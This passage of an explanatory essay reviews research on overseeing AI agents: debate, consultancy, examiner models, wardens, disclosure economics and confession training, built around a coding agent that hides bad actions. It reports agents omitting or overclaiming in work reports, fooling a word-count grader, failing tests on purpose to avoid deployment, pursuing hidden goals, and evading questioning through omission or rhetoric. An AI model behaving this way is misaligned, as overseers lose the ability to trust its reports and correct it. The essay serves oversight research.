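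Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice splits up her claim and states which parts are true. Bob wins immediately if he can show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise he picks a part at random, using weights calculated from the structure of the argument, and they repeat the process on that part. In the studies example, Bob picks one that Alice says supports the drug. If her overall claim is false, at least a quarter of those studies do not support it, so he has at least a one in four chance of catching her. If she had claimed a majority of 50 out of 99, he might have had to check all 50 to find one that did not.

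With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim on each attempt, so about 190 attempts give him a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would mean judging 970,299 small claims. The guarantee holds for each question, not only on average, and each side's best strategy is to be honest whatever the other does.

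Bob needs to understand how the argument fits together but not where the mistake is, so he picks his questions at random, with some weighted more heavily than others. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if the only way to learn what a human would decide is to ask one.

One bad action makes the coding agent's overall claim false. The protocol would therefore either reject the claim as too sensitive or give Bob a one in 200 chance per question of finding the bad action, the same as checking entries at random. An adversarial model can improve on those odds only if it can read the log and predict, without asking, which entries the overseer would object to.

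### Models that examine other models

Researchers have also tested models as questioners without a full debate. In *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023), one language model made a factual claim and a second, the examiner, asked it questions to find out whether the claim was true. The examiner could ask up to five rounds of follow-up questions before giving a verdict. In some tests, ChatGPT played both roles.

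When the researchers ran each examination three times and took the majority verdict, ChatGPT caught 76% to 84% of its own false claims, depending on the set of questions. When they only asked the model whether it was sure, it caught 18% to 36%. In similar tests with GPT-3, the share of false claims caught fell by six or seven percentage points when the researchers left out the follow-up questions.

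Between 13% and 18% of the claims that the examiner, ChatGPT, rejected by majority were correct. The 9% to 15% of examinations that ended without a clear verdict counted as rejections.

The examiner's worst failures came when the examined model's false answers agreed with one another. One model claimed that an octahedron has eight corners (it has six). When the examiner asked how many corners an octahedron has, the model again said eight. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examined model had given further false answers. These models were mistaken and were not trying to hide anything. An agent that deliberately keeps its false answers consistent should be harder to catch this way.

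Later work also checked answers against outside evidence. In *PICon*, Kim, Im and colleagues (2026) tested models that stand in for human research participants by claiming to be people with particular ages, jobs and families. They borrowed three techniques from a declassified 1954 CIA report on Hungarian secret police interrogations: asking connected follow-up questions, confronting the subject with outside facts and asking for the same information again later. In each session, the questioning model asked 10 standard questions and then 40 based on earlier answers. It also searched the web to check details, such as whether a university offered a course that the tested model claimed to teach.

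Kim and colleagues treated evasive answers as failures to cooperate. Their score for internal consistency combines the share of questions that a model properly answers with the share of its answers that avoid contradiction, and it falls closer to the lower of the two. A model that never contradicts itself but evades half the questions scores 0.67 out of 1. The researchers also interrogated 63 people the same way, and none of the eight groups of models matched them overall. An overseer could similarly test the questions on agents known to be honest, to learn how often they evade questions or contradict themselves.

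Questions written for a particular conversation are now common in research on deception. In the dataset described in *Telling FIBS* (2026), a model wrote 51% of the follow-up questions to fit the conversation, and the rest came from fixed lists. Some of the questions ask the speaker to commit to specifics or to the implications of an earlier answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests asking a model follow-up questions after a test and running a falsehood detector on its replies. This could help with evasive agents if pointed questions push them into plain lies. But a model can state something false out of habit, without believing it is false, so the detector might still flag an agent that was not trying to deceive anyone.

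### What an informed questioner is worth

The formula for random draws also applies to pointed questions. If each has a chance p of hitting a bad action in the coding agent's log, and the questions are independent, the chance that m questions hit at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

| Chance that one question hits | Chance of a hit in 5 questions | Chance of a hit in 20 questions | Questions for a 95% chance |
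|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | More than 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 67% | 99% | 14 |
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 29 |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 149 |

The questioner in the last row does no better than drawing entries at random. But even a questioner that picks a bad action only one time in ten reduces the number of questions needed from 149 to 29. This also helps an honest agent, which has far fewer questions to answer. The questioner will sometimes pick innocent actions that look suspicious, but in this example the overseer can judge any single action correctly, so dismissing a false accusation takes only the time needed to check the entry.

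The questions may not be independent. Suppose a questioner finds a bad action half the time on average, but only because it always recognises some kinds of misconduct and never recognises others. If the two kinds are equally common, the chance of success is 50% whether it asks five questions or 500. An overseer who measured only the average and assumed the questions were independent would expect 97% from five questions. To detect this error, the overseer has to plant several kinds of bad action in the test logs and check the results for each.

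Planted actions may also be easier to find than ones a capable agent has carefully hidden, so p could be lower in real cases. Random draws provide some protection against this. If the overseer adds 20 random draws to five pointed questions, the chance of finding a bad action is 33% even when the pointed questions are all useless, and 98% when each has a 50% chance of finding one.

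## Experiments with one expert and with two opposing experts

An adversarial model that finds a bad action still has to convince an overseer who knows less than either AI system. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from experiments comparing debate with consultancy, in which a judge questions a single expert who may be arguing for a wrong answer. This judge is in much the same position as an overseer who has to think of every question alone.

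### A story the judge cannot read

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges questions about science fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The judges could not read the stories, which averaged about 28,000 characters. The experts had read them and could quote short passages, and software highlighted every genuine quotation so that the judges could trust it. In debates, two experts each defended one of the answers. In consultancies, a single expert defended an answer that the researchers picked at random, so it was right about half the time.

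To keep the comparison fair, a lone expert could write twice as much per round as each debater. Judges could ask questions in both set-ups and chose when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. In the coding agent example, the story corresponds to the log, the quotations to log entries, and an expert defending a wrong answer to an agent with something to hide.

Most of the participants were students on New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a narrowly statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). When a consultant defended the wrong answer, the judge accepted that answer 40% of the time.

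Judges did worse with consultants than with debaters, even though they saw more of the story. Consultants revealed 5.8% of it on average, while each pair of debaters revealed 3.5%. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong (about 13 out of 25), the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Careful questioning sometimes drew the evidence out. In a debate, the judge depends less on asking the right question, because the other debater has read the story and can quote the missing passage.

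Consultancy judges also tended to be too confident. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who gives each answer 50% and stops immediately scores −1. One who gives the wrong answer 90% scores about −3.3, so the score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, which is worse than judges would have scored by giving each answer 50% and stopping immediately.

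When GPT-4 played the experts, judges did about equally well in debates (78% right) and consultancies (80%), with no clear difference between them. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one. This may be because they could catch a badly told lie but could never be sure that an honest expert wasn't lying. A test with an unskilled liar can therefore make an overseer's questions look more effective than they are.

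The researchers added the consultancies several months after the debates began, with a partly different group of participants, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. Earlier experiments with one or two rounds of debate had found no significant benefit. In those experiments, judges could skim the story for 90 seconds but could not question the debaters. Because the designs differed in several ways, we cannot tell how much the judges' questions contributed to the later success.

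### A human or a model as questioner

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of story but made GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, the expert in every session. It wrote 16 versions of each argument and submitted the one a model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right in 88% of debates, 78% of consultancies and 60% of cases where they had no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

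The human judges worked in four set-ups, which differed in who asked the questions:

| Set-up | Who questioned the experts | Who chose the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate without questions | Nobody | A human who read the transcript |
| Debate with questions | A human | The same human |
| Consultancy with a model asking | GPT-4-Turbo | A human who read the transcript |
| Consultancy with a human asking | A human | The same human |

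Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they asked the debaters questions. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since judges can use questions to steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. When models judged a larger set of debates, adding questions from GPT-4-Turbo lowered the judges' accuracy.

In consultancies, it made no significant difference whether GPT-4-Turbo or the human judge asked the questions. This comparison is the closest these experiments come to testing who should ask the questions, but it gives little evidence of how an adversarial model that has read the coding agent's log would perform. As questioner, GPT-4-Turbo had not read the story, so it knew no more about the right answer than the human did. It was also the same model as the expert and had no instructions to prove the expert wrong. The three rounds left room for only about two sets of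 questions.

Khan and colleagues read every transcript where a human judge chose wrongly. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge could not extract key evidence from an expert defending the wrong answer. The expert typically quoted passages that seemed to support its answer and avoided those that would disprove it. When the judge asked for contrary evidence, the expert often produced none, and the judge could not tell whether it was hiding something or there was nothing to find.

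In 67% of the mistakes in debates, by contrast, the expert defending the right answer had used the evidence poorly, usually by choosing the wrong quotations. An overseer who hands the questioning to an adversarial model therefore depends on how well that model picks its evidence.

This contrast grew as the experts became more persuasive. Model judges became less accurate as Khan and colleagues made the consultants more persuasive, but more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. If this holds for agents, an overseer who questions a single agent, with no opposing agent, will find the job harder as models improve, even if their questions stay just as good.

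One result suggests that longer questioning can help. Model judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues extended consultancies to as many as six rounds. Khan and colleagues suspect that a judge who asks more questions becomes less inclined to agree with the expert. Experts became less persuasive with each round whether they defended the wrong answer or the right one, so an honest agent might also lose some credibility in a long interrogation. Longer sessions also let the expert supply more quotations, which may explain some of the improvement.

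### Letting the expert choose its side

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared one expert with two opposing experts on nine tasks, using models as both experts and judges. In some tasks, the experts could read a text that the judge could not see. In others, such as mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the experts but was often a weaker model.

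Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the experts their answers. Against the harder baseline of a judge who answers alone, debate did better when the experts had a text the judge couldn't see, except with the weakest judge, but it brought little or no benefit elsewhere. Cutting the sessions from three rounds to one made no significant difference, even in consultancies, where a single round leaves little room for questions and answers. The improvement that Khan and colleagues saw in longer consultancies therefore looks less dependable. Kenton and colleagues did not let judges ask questions in debates because Khan and colleagues had found no benefit from it.

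Kenton and colleagues also point out that consultancy is easy to beat when the lone expert has to defend the wrong answer half the time. An overseer is more likely to meet an agent that chooses its own position and is usually right. To study this case, which they call open consultancy, they selected the sessions where the expert had defended the answer it would have given by itself. In open debate, the matching version of debate, one expert defends the answer it would have given and the other has to oppose it.

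The experts' answers were right 88% of the time on tasks with a hidden text, 84% on other text tasks and 71% on questions with images. In open consultancies, judges found the expert about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. If an agent is right about its own conduct 88% of the time, an overseer who believes everything it says will also be right 88% of the time, but will miss every case of misconduct that the agent denies.

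Judges in open debates were much better than judges in open consultancy at noticing when the first expert was wrong, but somewhat less likely to believe it when it was right. On tasks with a hidden text, the added doubt lowered accuracy more than the better error detection raised it, so open consultancy was more accurate overall. An overseer who cares most about catching rare misconduct might still prefer open debate, even though it would mean doubting honest agents more often.

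### Judges who begin with an opinion

The models in these three studies are now several generations old, and the judges began with little reason to favour either answer. An overseer usually starts with an opinion, if only because most agents turn out to have behaved well. Later experiments have examined what happens when the judge starts with one too.

In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5 freely, and knew that it was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answers were right for exactly three of the four. They also taught participants questioning techniques such as asking for specific facts before asking for help with the whole problem,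 and testing each possible answer in a fresh conversation.

Participants were right about 56% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. Copying the model's answers would have given them 75%. The model had the wrong answer to 192 of the 768 questions, and participants still got 72 of those right. In 40 of these cases, they had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the right answer together from its replies. In another 20, the model had switched to supporting the right answer. But participants also gave the wrong answer to about 100 of the 576 questions where the model had been right, so their doubts about correct answers more than cancelled the benefit of exposing mistakes through good questioning.

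Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This made no significant difference to their overall accuracy, but they did better than the others when the model was wrong. Reading the opposing case first seems to have made them less willing to defer to the model.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. The original researchers partly credited careful questioning for this result. But on questions of factual knowledge, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right than those who did not. People may ask more questions when they are already confused, so this does not show that questioning did harm. It does suggest that much of the success came from a simpler strategy of answering for themselves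 when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they did not.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. Half the judges held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half were sceptical of them. GPT-4o played the experts, and judges could ask questions in both consultancies and debates. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. The advantage of debate was about 15 percentage points for people with mainstream beliefs and 5 points for sceptics, but the difference for sceptics was not statistically significant.

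The average for consultancies hides how strongly judges followed the expert:

| The consultant argued for | The judge's first answer was | Sessions | Judges who were right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Right | 135 | 90% |
| The right answer | Wrong | 83 | 75% |
| The wrong answer | Right | 140 | 49% |
| The wrong answer | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

Across all the rows, judges ended up right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when the consultant was wrong. About half of the judges who began with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it, even though they could ask any question they liked. An overseer with a correct suspicion about the coding agent could be talked out of it in the same way.

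Debate still helps human judges more than consultancy does when the experts are newer models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert on ten unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with 507 participants across their experiments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than two in five judges wrong. Accuracy in consultancies went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group started with more wrong answers, so it had more room to improve, but it also finished about nine points ahead.

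Accuracy rose from 43.1% with one judge to 62.5% when several people read the same debate, answered separately and then voted. Giving more weight to confident judges raised it to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve their answers further. For an important case, an overseer could therefore show the same transcript to several people and collect their verdicts before they discuss it.

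### Models as judges

An overseer may also be an AI system, and the results for model judges are mixed. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Consultancy also lowered Sonnet 4's accuracy. The larger models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so it could correct few errors but could lead them to change many correct answers.

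Rahman and colleagues found that model judges told to take on the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people were right in 78.5% of debates, more often than the human judges. However, a model may have learned the facts about COVID-19 during training, and it could not have learned what the coding agent did with another team's password that way. An overseer should therefore be slow to assume that a model that judges public facts well will also judge an agent's conduct well.

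*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for why debate helps some model judges and not others. In the experiments, one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its solution. In the debate version, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. Neither had to defend a view it thought was false. The judge, a weaker model that could see the problem and the solution, had to decide whether the solution was right.

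Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model arguing and a weaker one judging. They used a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and had no effect on the other two. In the three pairs where it helped, the judges' acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points for wrong solutions and stayed about the same for right ones. An overseer would want an adversarial model to have this effect, because it catches more misconduct without making honest agents much more likely to be rejected.

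The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. One of the judges that did not benefit, gpt-oss-20B, did less checking when a critic was present. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had checked the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic and 16% to 31% of the time with one. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs of models. It suggests that before appointing an adversarial model, an overseer could test whether the model is better than the overseer at spotting planted faults, and whether the overseer still looks up the log entries that the model cites.

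A single criticism gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Letting the judge ask questions also had no significant effect in a pilot test. For a finished job like the coding agent's, it may be enough for an adversarial model to list the worst-looking entries once and the overseer to check them.

### Rhetoric and private advice

Debate gives both sides a chance to correct false statements, but it doesn't stop them from influencing the judge in other ways. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read debates about detective stories and decided which of two suspects was guilty. The facts of the story stayed the same, but in most of the debates one side used a rhetorical trick: extra length, needless jargon, logical fallacies, or repeated appeals to whatever information came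 first.

The tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average, and the researchers gave them to the right and wrong sides equally often. The true effect could plausibly be from about 3 to 14 points, and the experiment was too small to show which tricks worked. Liu and colleagues kept only the tricks that changed the verdict of at least one model judge, so an average attempt at a trick might have a smaller effect. Still, these debaters had to stick to the facts, as an evasive agent would. An agent that buries a login in a 40-page account might benefit from the account's length as well as from where it put the login. A biased adversarial model could use the same methods against an honest agent.

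The judges in this study could not ask questions and had no adviser of their own to point out the tricks. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested such an adviser. A person discussed a decision with an AI system while a second model, the warden, followed the conversation and could send the person a private warning after each turn. The warden could not see the first system's private reasoning, talk to that system or block its messages.

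Each of 120 people had four such conversations, in which they chose a job candidate, a business strategy and an investment, and decided whether to give a coding agent access to their files. In half the conversations, the AI system had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. It achieved that goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The warden was a weaker model than the system it monitored, so an adviser may not need to be as capable as the agent to be useful.

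The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI system had no hidden goal, the share of people who made the appropriate decision fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, for instance, the warden too often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for manipulation. The result was better in the file task, where people who became wary of a harmless coding agent usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading the particular file it needed, rather than refusing to help.

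With an adviser, the overseer still chooses the questions, and the agent has a harder time changing the subject unnoticed. A warden could point out that the coding agent had answered a question about a different password. But Wachowiak and colleagues tested whether people could resist bad advice about a decision they had yet to make, and participants could see most of the relevant information, such as the two candidates' profiles. If an agent shows the overseer three genuine log entries and omits a fourth, a warden that sees only the conversation cannot reveal the omission.

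### What the second expert adds

The opponent in a debate decides which claims to contest, brings new evidence, explains why that evidence matters and replies to the other side. Debate could beat consultancy because of any of these, so the experiments don't show that an informed opponent asks better questions than an uninformed judge. In the story experiments, the new evidence probably mattered a great deal, since the most common mistake in consultancies was failing to obtain it.

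The experiments by Elasky and colleagues separate some of these possibilities. Extra rounds of rebuttal added almost nothing. Replacing the critic with a second model that solved the problem independently and argued for its own solution did not close the gap on the programming problems, so extra argument alone was not enough. That leaves the critic's objection, together with its verdict on whether the solution is right. Judges who benefited became about as accurate as the critic, as one would expect if they mostly adopted its verdict, although they usually also checked the solution.

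None of these experiments used cross-examination of saved copies of the experts, so the experts could read the earlier rounds and adjust their answers. They could also ignore a question, and it was up to the judge to notice. The finding that judges' questions add nothing to a debate therefore applies to questions that an expert can anticipate and answer vaguely.

Consultancy also gives the judge less power than a real overseer can have, because the expert chooses the quotations even though the judge chooses the questions. Zhang and colleagues describe their question-and-answer review as a kind of consultancy, but their questioner can check each answer against the original records, as can an overseer with the coding agent's log. The 74% figure is a reason to worry about overseers who rely on the agent for evidence, and it would probably be lower for overseers who can look things up.

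Questions about a story also differ from questions about an agent's own actions. Both debaters have read the whole story, while an adversarial model has only the log of what the agent did. If the coding agent says that it switched off the security check because it believed a manager had approved the change, the log may contain nothing that its opponent can quote in reply. The story judge also picks between two answers, knowing that one is right, while the overseer has to decide whether 200 actions were acceptable without knowing how many were not.

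The experts in most of these studies had no misconduct to conceal either. They defended wrong answers because the researchers told them to, and developers had trained many of the models to be honest. Khan and colleagues chose plausible wrong answers partly because their models often conceded when they had to argue for the wrong side. Training could make experts harder to question or easier to trust. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that training through debate makes models less likely to earn high scores by exploiting flaws in how another AI system grades them. They also cite experiments where debaters learned to exploit a model judge's weaknesses.

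A direct test of the effect of who chooses the questions would use one expert throughout and vary only who chooses. The judge would ask the questions in one group of sessions, a model that had read the story would ask them in another, and in a third the expert would decide what to address. For the results to help an overseer decide what to do about the coding agent, the test would also have to replace the story with the log of a job the expert had done, and include many jobs where it had done nothing wrong.

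## When the agent picks what it is asked

The overseer can get an honest coding agent to name the four bad actions with a single question, "What should I have asked you?" An agent that has done nothing wrong gives a short answer, so this question burdens honest agents less than any other kind of questioning.

An agent can choose what to be asked in three ways:

- It can respond to an open invitation, like the question above.
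- It can write a self-report when the task is over, covering whatever it thinks the overseer should know.
- It can write its own verification questions, such as "Did I change any security settings?", and then answer them.

In each case, a dishonest agent can leave out the four bad actions. Letting the agent choose its questions therefore works only if something leads it to raise facts that hurt it. Economists have described one way this could happen, and AI developers are trying to train agents to raise such facts.

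### What agents leave out

Agents leave a lot out of their reports even when nobody has given them a reason to hide anything. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned facts from the records of 37 coding tasks into 4,799 questions. The agents that had done the work got 93.6% right when the researchers asked them directly. A separate model got 52.0% right from the agents' reports alone and 92.7% from the full record. One agent noticed that its change could cause a server error for some users who changed their password and then switched devices, but it did not mention this in its progress reports.

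So the agents could supply most of the missing information when asked. But Xu and colleagues drew their questions from the full record, which an overseer has not read. Human annotators found that, for more than half of the missing information, the report mentioned the event but gave too little detail to answer the question. An overseer who checks only whether a report mentions an event will overestimate how much it reveals.

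Some of this is ordinary brevity. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents' reports mentioned about one action in 11. At that rate, the coding agent would mention 18 of its 200 actions, and most overseers would not want to hear about the rest. But the reports covered about the same share of the work whether or not a person later had to correct it, so low coverage was not a sign of trouble.

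In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files and explain how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not look at every file, even though the researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw one distinctive line of it. The agent claimed to have covered everything in 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, did not disclose the gap in another 27.5%, and admitted it in only about one in five. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

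Models differed in how they misled the reader. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 36 of 100 runs but never misled the reader by omission alone. Grok-4.6 made false claims in only eight runs but failed to mention the gap in 54. A test that counted only false statements would rank Grok-4.6 as more honest, although its reports misled the reader more often.

When someone else challenges them, some agents will concede a point they would not have raised themselves. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases where a user disputed a claim in a report and the agent then acknowledged that the claim was inaccurate or unsupported. These cases cannot show how often a challenge succeeds, because the researchers selected only cases where the agent made such an admission.

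Researchers were trying to measure this kind of gap before agents worked unattended for hours. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compares two ways of picking the best of several model-written answers. One uses a model's judgement of whether each answer has flaws, and the other uses the severity of the flaws that a model states in a written critique. If the judgements pick better answers than the critiques do, the model can recognise flaws that it does not state. The critiques did better on three synthetic tasks, including addition and alphabetical sorting, but a fair comparison was difficult because humans had checked whether the critiques were valid, which gave them an advantage. The newer results from Xu and colleagues are more useful to an overseer because they compare what agents can answer about their own work with what the agents report.

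### Why silence might give an agent away

According to a well-known argument, people who choose what to disclose will end up disclosing almost everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagines a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. He can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the buyer will assume that anything missing is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything.

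Economists call the process unravelling. Suppose each agent has taken zero to four bad actions, with each number equally common, and can either prove its true number or stay silent. The overseer assumes that a silent agent has taken the average number of bad actions among silent agents. Each agent wants the overseer's estimate of its number to be as low as possible.

| Bad actions of the agents still silent | Estimate for a silent agent | Who does better by disclosing |
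|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2 | Agents with 0 or 1 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 3 | Agents with 2 |
| 3 or 4 | 3.5 | Agents with 3 |
| 4 | 4 | Nobody |

The agents with the fewest bad actions disclose their records to avoid being judged with the rest. Silence then looks worse, so the agents with the next fewest disclose too. In the end, only agents with four bad actions have no reason to disclose, and people can infer their records from their silence.

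Sanford Grossman published a similar result in the same year. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) states the condition that the sender must be able to prove any true claim. The coding agent can't easily do this. It can prove that it opened the password file by citing one log entry, but to prove that it did nothing else wrong, it has to take the overseer through the other 199. Without that review, the overseer can't tell whether an agent that admits only to an untidy database change did anything else wrong. In a version of Milgrom's model where the buyer cannot detect withholding, the salesman reports the data that favour him and withholds the rest.

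The overseer could give the agent a form with a space for every password it used, every setting it changed and every outside website it contacted, so that omissions would show up as blanks. But the overseer would have to think of the headings, and so would be choosing the questions again.

### Honest silence and trusting overseers

Unravelling also fails when a silent agent might have nothing to disclose. Dye showed this in 1985, and *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises the reason: if the audience is unsure whether the sender is informed, it cannot tell whether a silent sender is withholding information or has none.

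Suppose that 50 of 100 agents have lost the records they would need to prove anything, and that these agents average two bad actions each. Of the other 50, ten have no bad actions, ten have one, and so on up to four. If the agents with three or four stay silent along with the 50 that lost their records, the 70 silent agents have 170 bad actions among them, an average of about 2.4. The agents with three or four are better off with that estimate than with the truth, so they have no reason to speak. An agent that did nothing wrong but lost its records gets the same estimate.

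If even a few agents have lost their records, the worst agents can benefit from staying silent too. When ten of the 100 have lost theirs, agents with three bad actions do better by disclosing, but agents with four can stay silent and get an estimate of about 3.3. Coding agents that replace their records with summaries create this kind of doubt about whether a silent agent has lost a detail or is withholding it. An overseer can reduce the doubt by saving each summary and the text it replaced, so that an agent that has lost a detail can show when it did.

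The effort required to prove a claim has a similar effect, because agents whose news is not good enough to justify it will stay silent.

The argument also assumes that the audience is suspicious enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this by having people play a simple game in which a sender had private information and could disclose it to a receiver, who had to act on it. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Their expectations of how receivers would react were accurate on average, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

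In the example with five kinds of agent, an overseer who assumes that every silent agent is average will estimate that each one took two bad actions, no matter how many clean agents have already spoken. Agents with three or four bad actions can then stay silent indefinitely. An overseer who seldom finds out what silent agents did gets little feedback that might correct this mistake.

### What models report without training

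Models do not necessarily weigh disclosure the way the economic argument assumes. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. Some tasks were mathematics or science problems with a hint or an apparently leaked answer. Others asked for personal advice and included facts about the user, such as age, that could bias the advice. GPT-5 judged whether each session contained misbehaviour to report.

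When use of the tool was optional, the models filed only about 16% as many reports as there were cases that deserved one. This rose to about 147% when the researchers tied the models' evaluation to using the tool. The extra reports were about minor faults, and no model ever reported high-severity misbehaviour as high-severity. In one case that GPT-5 considered severe, DeepSeek-V4-Flash filed a report but called the problem a "low-severity bias". A dishonest coding agent would be expected to behave the same way if it confessed to something among its 196 ordinary actions.

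Golchin and Wetter attribute the low reporting rate to unwillingness, because all four models are good at using tools. But a model may also fail to report a hint because it didn't detect the hint's influence on its answer. That explanation doesn't apply to the coding agent's upload of the company's code.

### Rewarding honest confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to admit misbehaviour. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answers a request, it receives an instruction to write a confession, with three parts:

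1. It lists every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have followed.
2. It says whether the answer followed each one, and gives evidence.
3. It lists anything that was uncertain or required a difficult judgement.

During training, a separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheats and admits it can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for confessing.

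*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model that learns to fool the reward model for its answers might not learn to fool the one for its confessions. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the trick earns more reward on average. In its confession, the model could deny the trick and again have a 50% chance of fooling the confession grader. But it can easily show how the trick worked, so as long as an honest admission convinces that grader more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than denying it.

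In one test, OpenAI trained a model with a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the grader by writing the required word count after each sentence, whatever the real count was. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model confessed to nearly all of its failures.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model disobeyed and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, including those where it obeyed. The share of failures left unconfessed therefore depends on how often the model disobeyed. It would be a tenth if the model disobeyed in 44% of cases, and half if it disobeyed in 8.8%. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to real confusion, as when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its error.

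Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because even beforehand the model seldom confessed to something it had not done. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to admit that it had broken a particular instruction. The result was reversed in one test, where the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. After training, the model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but left out the most important fact, that it had done so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these confessions as borderline cases.

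The agent also has less incentive to be honest when it claims that nothing else went wrong. The grader can check an admission by looking at one thing, but it must search the whole job to check that nothing was left out. If the coding agent confesses to an untidy database change and the grader does not find the stolen password, the agent earns nearly full marks. In OpenAI's word-count test, the user's request named the rule that the model broke, so leaving that rule off the list would have been obvious. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly when asked about something but not reveal problems that nobody knew to ask about.

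### Training a habit of reporting

A model can also learn to confess from simple examples. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. In half of them, the model gave a wrong answer and then admitted it when the user asked whether the answer was true. They then gave the model longer tasks with a goal it was told to keep confidential. For instance, it had to book visitors' flights only on American Airlines, even though other airlines were much cheaper.

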